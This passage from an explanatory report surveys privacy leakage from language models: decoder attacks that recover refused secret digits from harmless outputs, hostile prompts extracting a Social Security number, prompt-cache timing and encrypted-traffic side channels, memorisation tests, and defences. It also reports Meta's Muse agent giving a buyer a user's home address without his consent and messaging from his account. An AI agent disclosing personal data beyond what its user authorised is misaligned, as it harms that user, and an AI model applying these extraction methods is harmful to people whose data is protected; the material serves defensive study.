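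Dong and colleagues propose a check that runs outside the model and does not depend on anyone's intentions. Before a tool call runs, a program compares its arguments with the protected values and looks up whether each value may go to that destination for that purpose. In a small trial on 12 saved sessions, it blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In a second trial on the same sessions, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorised ones. The program recognises only exact values and conversions that a developer registered in advance. It could stop an email that copied Julian's background-check note word for word, but not one that told Ethan about "some trouble with the law" in 2017.

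## Does a refusal keep a secret?

Checks for protected values, and most judges in disclosure tests, can catch a secret only if the text states or implies it. Suppose the personnel assistant has the four-digit door code of the payroll office in its context, with an instruction to keep it private. An employee asks for the code, and the assistant refuses. The employee then asks for a hundred random numbers for a staff raffle. The assistant's list doesn't include the code, so no check flags it. But a language model computes every token from its whole context, so the code may have affected which numbers the assistant produced. Someone who had studied the model closely might be able to infer the code from the list.

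### A guessing game

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of leak as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger picks a model and a context that contains a secret. The adversary sends the model prompts, reads the answers, and guesses a yes-or-no fact about the context, such as whether it mentions a pregnancy. To recover a number, the adversary guesses one digit at a time, choosing among ten values.

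The adversary sees only the text of the answers, as any customer would, but can prepare beforehand. It buys access to the same model, writes its own confidentiality instruction, inserts secrets of its own choosing and collects the answers. From these it estimates *P*(*r* | *p*, *b*), the probability that the model gives answer *r* to prompt *p* when the hidden fact has the value *b*. In the game itself, it receives *k* answers and chooses the *b* for which this product is largest:

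*P*(*r*₁ | *p*₁, *b*) × *P*(*r*₂ | *p*₂, *b*) × … × *P*(*r*ₖ | *p*ₖ, *b*)

Nobody can list the probability of every possible answer, so the researchers mostly used a *decoder*, a small language model they trained to predict the secret from an answer.

The researchers trained a separate decoder for each model because models leak secrets in different ways. In one experiment, they sent real users' requests to models that were protecting a single digit, then deleted every digit from the answers. For GPT-5.4, the length of the answer was the best remaining clue, and a decoder that used it identified the secret digit 41 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, a numerical summary of the text's meaning worked better, and the decoder was right 61 per cent of the time. A decoder trained on one model sometimes worked on another, but usually less well.

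### What the decoders recovered

The eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. The researchers then asked for harmless things such as lists of random numbers, tables of invented data and recipes.

With one-digit secrets, the decoders were right every time for six of the models, 99 per cent of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast and 37 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. With two digits, they recovered every secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered the whole number in 82 per cent of cases from Opus and 44 per cent from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A blind guess at four digits would succeed 0.01 per cent of the time.

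The result for Opus depended on adapting the requests. After guessing the first digit, the adversary asked for more random numbers that began with it, then repeated this for each later digit. With fixed requests, recovery from Opus was only 44 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapting the requests lowered recovery from 44 to 23 per cent.

Fairoze and colleagues report that secrets of four or more digits could be recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano no more often than by chance. But they also report that the first digit of an eight-digit secret could be recovered more than 30 per cent of the time from every model except GPT-5.4 nano. Grok 4.1 Fast therefore seems to have protected the whole number better than its first digit.

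### Counting the bits that remain

The researchers also measured how uncertain the decoder remained after reading the answers, which accuracy does not show. A two-digit secret has 100 equally likely values, or log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of uncertainty. If the decoder gives the correct digit a probability *q*, the uncertainty left about that digit is −log₂ *q*. That is 0 bits if the decoder is certain, 1 bit if *q* is one half, and 3.32 bits if it has learned nothing and *q* is one tenth. The researchers averaged this uncertainty over the test secrets for each digit and added the two averages.

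Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers removed about 6.1 of the 6.64 bits, leaving 0.54. The remainder is 0.27 bits per digit, as if the decoder had given each correct digit a probability of 2^(−0.27), or about 0.83. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other models.

| Model, two-digit secrets | Digits guessed correctly | Bits still uncertain | Equivalent probability for the right digit |
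|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 | 0.16 |
| No leak | 10% | 6.64 | 0.10 |

A decoder can pick the right digit while giving it a probability of only one half, as long as every other digit gets less. The accuracy and bit figures in the same table row may also come from different prompts or decoders, because the researchers report the best result for each measure. For the two resistant models, 6.52 and 6.62 bits of the secret remained unknown, which is almost all of it.

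### Why avoiding a number gives it away

Fairoze and colleagues think the models leak the secret number because they avoid producing it. A list of 1,000 random two-digit numbers would omit any particular number only about once in 23,000 attempts, so if 47 never appears in a model's list of that length, it is probably the secret. Real models also produce some numbers more often than others even without a secret, so the decoder needs training to distinguish this bias from avoidance of the secret.

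The researchers measure this avoidance, which they call *suppression*, as

1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret ÷ rate expected by chance)

A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret at the chance rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 for two-digit secrets, so it wrote the secret at 37 per cent of the chance rate.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from contexts that contained several numbers, only one of which was protected. Decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models in this test, but recovered the unprotected numbers at about the chance rate. A decoder that merely detected numbers in the context would have recovered both kinds.

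Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Opus suppressed its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did and still leaked more.

The wording of the instruction also affected how much Opus leaked. When a long, formal policy told it to protect a two-digit secret, the decoder got 64 per cent of the digits right, compared with 43 per cent under the standard instruction and 5 per cent under a single casual sentence. The decoder had trained only on answers written under the standard instruction, which may partly explain the low score for the casual sentence. But unfamiliarity can't explain why the decoder scored higher under the formal policy, which was just as unfamiliar, than under the standard instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally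 under every wording.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found that stricter wording had the opposite effect. They studied models whose weights anyone can download, so they needed no decoder. They inserted each candidate PIN into the prompt, calculated how likely the model was to write the observed lists of numbers, and chose the PIN that made the lists most likely. With about 20 lists from Qwen3-8B, they recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly, after discarding every list that contained the PIN or a near copy of it.

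In an easier test, where they had to choose between four PINs and no PIN, a single list was enough to choose correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. This fell to 60 per cent when the instruction also told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, and to 44 per cent when it warned of an audit for leaks. The two studies may disagree because their instructions asked for different things. A policy that forbids any mention of a number encourages the model to avoid it, whereas an instruction to write as if the number had no influence discourages both using and avoiding it. The models also differ greatly in size, so the wording may not fully explain the disagreement.

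### Secrets in stories and emails

Secrets that are not numbers can leak in a similar way. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but one story written with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. A second model, given a secret word and two stories, picked the story written with that word up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

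When the researchers told the models to avoid any theme connected with the word, most strayed so far from it that the reader tended to choose the wrong story, about three times in four for Opus. Someone who knew this could reverse the reader's choice and usually be right. But readers named the word outright in only 2 of 210 attempts under this stronger instruction, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary one. A secret can affect an answer only if the model has some choice about what to write, and short jokes leaked nothing because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was.

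Fairoze and colleagues also tried to detect personal memories in the context of Claude Opus 4.6, using one invented user profile. In one case, Opus wrote an email about the user's productivity. The email never mentioned adoption, but the decoder correctly inferred that the context included a note about reading two books on the subject.

Across 15 such memories, the decoder flagged 64 per cent of those present, but also about 32 per cent of those absent. When the researchers tuned it to match the false-alarm rate of a model judge that looks for explicit disclosure, it detected 14 per cent of the memories, while the judge detected 8 per cent. An employer who acted on these guesses would often be wrong about the person. Microsoft counts an inference as a vulnerability only if the attacker reaches sufficient accuracy, and the four-digit codes from Opus are much more likely to meet that condition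 than these memories.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know which model the target uses. To prepare the adaptive attack on four-digit secrets, Fairoze and colleagues collected 200,000 answers. At list prices this would cost about $5,000 for Opus and $11,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the attacker could then use the decoder against any product built on the same model. The attacker must also know how many digits the secret has, because the decoder always outputs a fixed number. Finally, the instruction has to name the protected field, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular value to avoid.

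The headline percentages are the highest results across 18 kinds of request and several decoders. Lists of random numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. An office assistant also holds many other details. When the secret was one line in a crowded memory file, exact recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 38 to 3 per cent for Opus, close to the 1 per cent expected by chance, but stayed at about 60 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main experiments date from April 2026 and do not cover models released since.

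The same researchers also attacked a personal assistant that had a nine-digit US Social Security number in its files. This time they used hostile prompts, so the result is not evidence about harmless requests. Neither Opus nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed the number when asked directly, but the researchers obtained all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus wrote the number in plain text in 69 of its trials, where an ordinary filter could have caught it.

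These findings support the cautious approach of information-flow control and give developers another reason to keep secrets such as the payroll code out of the context. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to write protected numbers exactly as often as any other numbers, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for secrets in ordinary language.

### Answers that arrive too quickly

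The systems that run a model can reveal information about a prompt even if the answer contains none. Many requests begin with the same long instructions. Providers therefore cache the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so that the answer begins sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at the start of another's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that the guess was right.

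*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in autumn 2024. The researchers compared response times for 250 new prompts and 250 prompts that were identical, except for the ending, to prompts another user had just sent. They detected caches shared among all customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported this.

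The researchers could confirm a guess but could not extract an unknown prompt piece by piece. They could not reliably detect whether one more token matched, and every guess enters the cache, which spoils repeated measurements. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three attacks that reconstructed prompts with complete success, but Gu and colleagues note that one earlier demonstration ran without network delays and took more than 200 measurements per token. Filling in a name or a diagnosis on a known form would be easier, because the attacker has fewer possibilities to test.

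According to *Governing the KV Cache*, three of these attacks work because the cache looks up text without checking whose it is. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, report that providers now generally share a cache only within one customer's account. This protects customers from one another only if each has a separate account. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches apart when customers connected directly. When they connected through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests under its own account, customers shared caches at all three. At Groq, every test prompt that one customer had sent was in the cache for another, and Groq's response included a count of cached tokens, so an attacker could detect this without timing responses. At OpenAI the figure was only 4.8 per cent. Customers who supplied their own provider key through OpenRouter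 were isolated. Fahey first contacted OpenRouter in November 2025, and it acknowledged the report but did not reply after receiving access to the code.

An employer has the same problem on a smaller scale if all its staff use the personnel assistant through one account. Sun and Xiao point out that some serving software already lets a customer restrict reuse to a single request, which stops the leak but gives up most of the savings. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in tests for *Mirage* that isolating users raised the typical wait for an answer by about 45 per cent on a medium-sized model.

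Both papers propose keeping the shared cache but delaying the reply until it would have arrived without the cache. In Sun and Xiao's tests, an attacker trying to tell a cached prompt from an uncached one could be right about 99 per cent of the time without protection and at most about 54 per cent with it. The protected system still handled up to 98 per cent as many requests as unrestricted sharing did.

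### Patterns in encrypted traffic

An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can see the size and timing of encrypted messages but not their contents. Chat assistants usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, and encryption preserves the length of each piece. An attack published in 2024 used these lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

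In the Microsoft study *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that an observer can recognise a conversation's topic even when a service sends its tokens in groups. They sent 28 models a hundred differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, repeating each one, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the traffic. For 17 models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct.

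The researchers also projected the results to a network where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. The estimate is fragile, because if the classifier found 20 per cent of the targets but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other conversations, five out of six alarms would be false. A test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions can't rule out an error rate that low, and McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these figures.

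OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, which hides the length of the tokens. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, yet Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, describes the remaining risk as no longer practical. Both can be true because a small loss of accuracy matters greatly when the topic is rare. Before the fixes, the classifier scored 90 per cent on one model, but if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, about 1 per cent of its alarms for that model would have been correct.

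Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, showed that encrypted traffic from unprotected systems still leaks information. Their classifier was 97.7 per cent accurate at identifying which of ten models had produced a stream of traffic, and 76.7 per cent accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request a user had made. They ran open models on their own server, and the classifier had to choose from a known list, so the results do not show whether the commercial fixes still work. Users who don't want to rely on those fixes can follow Microsoft's advice and request answers without streaming. An observer would then see roughly how long the whole answer was, but not the sequence of its parts.

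## Is emitted personal data memorised, public or invented?

A phone number in a chatbot's answer can come from the model's training data, private material in its context or a web search. The model may also have invented the number, which can still belong to somebody. Unwanted calls are the same nuisance to that person whatever the number's origin, but the four origins need different fixes, and not all of them involve a leak.

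| Origin | Evidence for it | Kind of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model gives the number with its tools off and nothing relevant in its context, and a model that never saw the data does not | Memorisation, which is a security matter if the number was not public | Block the answer now, and keep the number out of later training |
| Private context | The number is in the text that the software sent to the model | Context leakage, if the recipient should not have it | Fix the step that put it there |
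| Web search | The number is on a page that the search returned | No crossed access boundary, though giving it out may still break the norms under which the person published it | Correct or remove the page, or stop the assistant looking up private people |
| Invention | Neither the context nor the training data connects the number with the person or business in question | Inaccuracy | Answer only from a source |

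Data-protection law can apply to all four, and a vendor may rate a leak of training data by how confidential the data was. Applying the law and rating the leak both depend on knowing where the number came from.

### Wrong numbers

Meta's WhatsApp assistant once gave a user the phone number of a man named Gray as the helpline for the train company TransPennine Express. *To avoid admitting ignorance* quotes Meta's reply that the assistant does not learn from the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp or from their private conversations. Meta also pointed out that Gray's number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the helpline.

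Meta's last two facts support different explanations. If the number was on a public website, the model may have memorised it. If it began like the helpline's number, the model may have started writing the helpline's number and filled in the rest at random. Most British numbers have eleven digits, so the model would have had six left to fill in, with a million possible combinations. It would have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing Gray's number, which seems to rule out a guess.

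The fact that the number belonged to a real person does not show that the model had memorised it, because Gray came to public attention only after the assistant gave out his number. If 300,000 of the million possible endings were in use, about three random guesses in ten would reach somebody, and that person would have the same complaint. Better evidence for memorisation is that Gray's number was on his business website, where a model could have learned it. Asking the same question many times with web search switched off would help to distinguish memorisation from invention, since a memorised number would tend to recur while random endings would vary.

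In a more puzzling Spanish case from November 2026, Gemini and ChatGPT both gave an engineer's mobile number as the contact for pharmacies and shops, and at least eight strangers contacted him in three months. *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) treats the error as hallucination, while Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that experts were still looking for its source.

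Two chatbots from different companies would almost never invent the same number by picking digits at random. They may have found it on the same web page or learned it from the same faulty directory. Or the number may look like an example, with repeated or consecutive digits, so that both models tend to produce it when they make up a Spanish phone number. That would explain why it turned up for several unrelated businesses.

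An investigator could test this by asking both chatbots, with search off, for the phone numbers of shops that don't exist. If they give the engineer's number for those too, the models have not memorised a false fact about any one pharmacy, and correcting a pharmacy's web page will not help him.

A software developer in Israel began to receive customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Gizmodo (2026) assumes that training data was to blame, as news reports often do. That may be right, but the calls alone can't show where Gemini got the number.

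The origin of personal data is usually easier to establish when it comes from the user's own context. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. The address was correct, and Muse had it because a buyer collecting a keyboard needs to know where to go. The failure was sending it before Robb had agreed to the sale. Requiring the agent to ask before disclosing an address would have prevented this, but removing Robb's address from the training data would not have.

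### A stranger's bank balance

In September 2026, the assistant Instinct showed a user what looked like a stranger's financial document. Neither the user's screenshots nor the assistant's own account of the document could establish whether it was leaked or invented. The screenshots recorded only what appeared on the screen. The assistant's account was no better evidence than ChatGPT's denial in Check Point's demonstration, because a model normally cannot see what the servers did.

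The same uncertainty arose at Meta two months later. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts by Meta staff who were trying out Muse. One employee normally used it to check tides and fishing weather. Muse added an unrequested line giving his Capital One balance as $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance as $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him someone else's details.

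The posts give some support to both explanations. Other employees received messages about childcare or career advice that seemed meant for somebody else, which suggests that the software was mixing up accounts. But Muse had also made up information about purchases, so it could also have invented the balances. Meta called the cases isolated incidents, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). It also told TechCrunch that employees use different versions of Muse from the public's, according to *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026). Neither statement explains where the balances came from.

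Meta could settle the question if its servers kept the right records, most importantly the complete text sent to the model for that reply. If the balances are in that text, the model did not invent them, and the logs of memory searches and tool calls should show which account they came from. If the balances are missing, an investigator should check whether the reply was meant for another user, as in the ChatGPT cache fault of 2023. If the reply matches the request, by far the most likely explanation is that the model invented the balances.

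A company that has deleted the text might search its customers' linked accounts for the same figures, but a match would need careful interpretation. Suppose ten million users had each linked both kinds of account, with balances spread evenly between zero and $10,000. There are a million possible amounts, counting cents, so about ten users would have exactly $2,722.58 by coincidence. Finding one of them would prove very little. The expected number with both balances would be:

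10,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × (1/1,000,000) = 0.00001

If somebody did have both balances, a leak would be almost certain. Small or round amounts are more common among real balances, but that would hardly change the conclusion for two amounts this specific.

Another Muse case shows how quickly a record can reveal where personal data came from. An employee was alarmed when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not connected to it. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, so it had not broken Signal's encryption or guessed that the sister had written. The messages were the employee's own and no stranger learned anything, but she had not knowingly agreed to the access, and the fix is to change the default.

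### How to test for memorisation

A developer who controls training can plant a marker string, or *canary*, in the data and check whether the model has learned it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models memorise and leak canaries at rates that correlate with exposure during training.

Suppose the developer adds the sentence "Tom Adler's locker code is 582914", about a man who does not exist. There are a million six-digit codes. After training, the developer calculates how probable the model finds each code after the words "Tom Adler's locker code is", and ranks them. A model that had learned nothing would be equally likely to put the planted code anywhere in the ranking, so it would reach the top ten only once in 100,000 trials. The developer can express the result in bits:

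log₂(number of possible codes ÷ rank of the planted code)

A code ranked first out of 1,000,000 scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits, while one ranked 500,000th scores 1 bit. This test can detect memorisation too weak to show in an ordinary answer, because the code may rise to 200th place without the model ever writing it. However, only the company that trains the model can run the test, and it measures memorisation of a sentence that the model had no need to learn.

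Outsiders mostly test whether a model reproduces passages that they know or believe were in its training data. In the standard method, as described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and count a success if it writes the other 50 exactly. *Retracing the Past* (2025) similarly requires at least 50 consecutive tokens to match the training corpus.

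That 50-token threshold suits books, since nobody writes that much of a novel by chance, but it works poorly for personal data because a phone number takes up far fewer tokens. A model could recite hundreds of people's numbers, each in a separate sentence, without being counted as having memorised any of them. Studies of personal data therefore look for the exact number or address, but a model can guess such short strings more easily. If Jane Okafor works at a company whose email addresses all follow the pattern firstname.lastname, a model can write hers without having seen it.

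The remedy is to ask the same questions of a second model that never saw the data. Imagine a test on the web pages of 1,000 people:

| | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the model trained on the pages | 120 | 50 |
| Right answers from a similar model that never saw them | 80 | 0 |
| Estimated share memorised | 4.3% | 5.0% |

To get the last row, let *o* be the observed share of right answers, *g* the share that the second model guesses and *m* the share memorised. If the first model answers correctly whenever it has memorised an item or could have guessed it, and the two are independent, then:

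*o* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *m*, so *m* = (*o* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

For email addresses this is (0.12 − 0.08) ÷ 0.92, or about 0.043. After the correction, the model has memorised a slightly larger share of the phone numbers than of the email addresses, although it appears to leak email addresses more than twice as often in the raw counts.

Training a second model only to serve as a control takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use less by instead asking the same model about people whose pages went online after its training ended, but those people may differ from the first group, for instance in how often other sites mention them.

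### From GPT-2 to current models

In an early demonstration of this kind of leak in 2021, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then ranked the results by signs of memorisation. One sign was that a passage was much more predictable to the model than expected, as *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) recounts. They recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences of training text, some with rare and sensitive content, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from a range of models. They also found that simple, repetitive prompts could make ChatGPT depart from its usual behaviour and output training text.

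Companies have since trained their models to refuse such requests, but a refusal does not remove what a model has memorised. *Retracing the Past* cites work showing that further training on public or memorised text can undo the safeguards of commercial models and cause them to reproduce memorised text again. *Extracting books from production language models* found that extraction remained a risk for the commercial models it tested. Both results concern passages of text, from books in the second case, so they don't show how often a current assistant would output a private person's phone number.

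In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (October 2026) tested seven open models with one to seven billion parameters. They collected English web passages that led up to a Twitter handle, an email address or a phone number, gave each model the 200 tokens before that detail, and counted a leak only if the model continued with that exact detail. In English, the models recovered between 138 and 495 of what appear to have been 3,000 phone numbers, or 4.6 to 16.5 per cent.

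The researchers then translated the passages into four other languages. For these prompts, they also reported how many answers contained a detail of the right kind, correct or not. The table gives the French results for two of the models.

| Model and detail | Answers containing one | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Twitter handle | 2,284 | 492 | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, email address | 2,370 | 195 | 8.2% |
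| Llama 3.2 3B, phone number | 2,108 | 111 | 5.3% |
| GPT-J 6B, Twitter handle | 2,033 | 426 | 21.0% |
| GPT-J 6B, email address | 2,811 | 121 | 4.3% |
| GPT-J 6B, phone number | 1,547 | 18 | 1.2% |

About 19 of every 20 phone numbers that Llama wrote were wrong, and no model got more than 5.5 per cent correct in any of the four languages. Most of the wrong numbers are probably invented, but some may be real ones that the model had memorised from other pages or copied from the prompt. An attacker who collected Llama's 2,108 numbers would have 111 correct ones and no easy way to pick them out. People who own the other numbers could still receive calls.

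Nazare and colleagues conclude that models leak handles most and phone numbers least. In English, this is true only of the raw counts. They tested 9,005 handles and 3,000 phone numbers. If the English set was the same size as its translations, phone numbers had the highest leakage rate in five of the seven models. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 12.9 per cent for phone numbers and 6.1 per cent for handles.

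When the passages were translated into French, Llama 3.2 3B produced 90 per cent as many correct handles as in English, but only 29 per cent as many correct phone numbers. The researchers attribute the details it still produced correctly to memories that the model can reach from several languages. They checked 600 of the translated passages and found none online, so the models had probably not read them in French. Rewording a passage in English reduced correct output more than a faithful translation did, cutting correct handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third. The models' internal activations for a translated passage also mostly stayed closer to the original's than those for an English paraphrase did.

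Guessing could also explain part of the result. A handle often resembles its owner's name, and a faithful translation keeps that name just before the gap. The study has no control model that never saw the passages, so we can't tell how many handles the models guessed. For the Llama and Qwen models, nobody outside the companies knows whether the passages were in the training data. The researchers infer from the attacks' success that some were. This is convincing for a ten-digit phone number, which can't be worked out from a name, but much less so for a handle made from somebody's first and last names.

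A model can also leak fewer phone numbers because it writes fewer of them, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean better protection. Qwen2.5 3B leaked 35 phone numbers in French and 8 in German, but it wrote a phone number in 2,409 of its French answers and only 235 of its German ones, and the German numbers were more often correct. The German prompts had mostly stopped the model from writing phone numbers, and a different German prompt might start it again.

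### What developers count as a failure

In their own tests involving personal data, developers mostly check whether a model refuses improper requests. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, barred them from providing private or sensitive information about people even if it was available online. For public figures, the rule depended on the kind of information, so a model could give a public official's office phone number but not a personal one. A model could also use personal data from services the user had authorised, as long as it did so to serve that user's legitimate needs.

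MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a safety benchmark, defines its privacy hazard more narrowly, as answers containing sensitive, non-public personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. A number from a man's business website would not normally count under that definition. OpenAI's rule, by contrast, could cover a home address that anyone can find with enough searching.

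The open-source scanner garak includes a different kind of test, which gives the model a passage from a published book or newspaper with a name removed and checks whether the model can supply the name. A correct answer suggests that the model has memorised the passage, or at least knows the story. The test need not involve private information, so a high score is not evidence of a privacy failure, and a low score is only weak evidence that the model has not memorised personal data such as phone numbers.

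None of these tests would catch the wrong-number cases. The user who received Gray's number had asked for a train company's helpline, a request no model should refuse. A test for this fault would ask the model for the contact details of many businesses, including some that publish no number and some that do not exist, and compare every answer with the official listing. It would count an invented number as a failure whether or not a call to it had reached anyone.

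### Removing the data from the model

Memorisation rises steadily with the number of times a passage appears in the training data, so one defence is to delete duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text wrote out memorised passages about a tenth as often. Deduplication works best on text copied from site to site. It misses a phone number that appears on fifty pages in fifty different sentences, because the pages are not duplicates.

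Developers can also search for personal details and delete them before training. Nazare and colleagues note that this scales poorly to very large collections of web text. Developers must also judge which details to delete, because a model trained without any phone numbers can't tell people how to call an ambulance.

*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove a fact from a trained model. Earlier research summarised by Nazare and colleagues found that it often works only in the language the developers used for the removal. A fact deleted in English typically survived, word for word, in Spanish or Chinese. Someone who asks a company to delete her number should therefore want to know which languages it tested. The company should also reword its test questions, although the rewording experiment suggests that a close copy of the original page is more likely than a paraphrase to make the model reproduce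 memorised data.

*Differential privacy* is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much each record can change the model and adds random noise to hide what remains. For any possible result of the training, the guarantee is:

Pr(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it) + *δ*

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model Google released in 2025, has an ε of 2. Since e² is about 7.4, if a stranger had a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a particular phone number from the model when it wasn't in the training data, adding a single training record with that number could raise the chance to roughly seven or eight in a billion.

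Google tested VaultGemma with 50-token passages and detected no memorisation. But training the model to protect privacy left it about as capable as ordinary models from some five years earlier, which few companies would accept for a general assistant. The privacy guarantee also covers each stretch of training text separately, so the model could still learn a person's number if it appeared in hundreds of stretches.

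### Checking the answer

Developers can inspect a model's output instead of changing the model. Android Developers advises app makers to scan answers for patterns such as card numbers, email addresses and social security numbers, and to block or redact any match. This works well for card numbers, which an assistant rarely has a good reason to print. It is much less useful for phone numbers, because a pharmacy's public number and an engineer's private mobile number have the same pattern.

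Suppose 1,000 answers contain a phone number and ten of those numbers belong to private people. A filter that blocks every number stops all ten disclosures but also withholds 990 numbers that users needed. A better filter might block nine of the ten and wrongly block 5 per cent of the rest, or about 50 harmless answers. General safety filters can do far worse, as Llama Guard 4 did in the insurance test.

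Published results for such filters are sometimes hard to trust. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, proposes a small local model that removes secrets from a user's prompt before it goes to an outside company. This protects what enters the context rather than what comes out. The paper's summary reports that the local model removed every personal secret on a dataset of 1,000 samples, but the results section describes 40 prompts containing 60 personal secrets and 80 institutional ones, and reports that one of the models failed at the task. A filter that misses none of 60 secrets could still have a true miss rate as high as 5 per cent.

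For phone numbers, checking the source is more promising than checking the pattern. The software could allow a number only if it appears next to the business's name on a page the assistant has just retrieved. That would stop invented numbers and prevent a memorised one from appearing as some other company's helpline. The assistant would sometimes have to say that it could not find a number, including a few it would have remembered correctly. Wrong numbers from a faulty directory would still get through, so the Spanish engineer might keep receiving calls. The check would also pass a private person's real number from an old web page, because the source is genuine and the number is right.

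## Where undesirable output ends and a security effect begins

If an assistant gives out a private person's number from an old web page, that person may get unwanted calls even though nobody has learned a secret. A company that receives a complaint about an output can separate such cases from leaks by asking two questions about what followed:

- Security: does anyone now have data or powers that they were not authorised to have and could not readily have obtained otherwise?
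- Other harm: was anyone hurt in another way?

"Authorised" here means authorised by whoever is responsible for the data. An access list is usually good evidence of what that person decided, but it can be wrong, as in the Context Kubernetes accident. An output that stops authorised people from using the service also counts as a security effect. TecnetOne, an IT company, describes a Word document with a hidden prompt that made Microsoft's Copilot crash. One crashed conversation is a nuisance, but it would be a denial of service if the document sat in a shared folder and stopped Copilot working for a whole department.

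The words "could not readily have obtained otherwise" exclude a phone number listed in a public directory. Vendors apply similar limits. OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that only return information easily found with a search engine, and in 2023 Google excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools. The exclusion works less well for collections of facts. Someone's address, gym timetable and car registration might each be online, but an assistant might list all three in a minute when a stalker could need days to find them.

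### The six outputs

The table applies both questions to the personnel assistant's six outputs and adds the likely verdict of each of the four views.

| Output | Security effect? | Other harm? | AI vendors | Contextual integrity | System designers | Data-protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's salary from a closed file | Yes | Yes, to the colleague | Vulnerability | Inappropriate flow | Failure to check the requester | Personal data breach |
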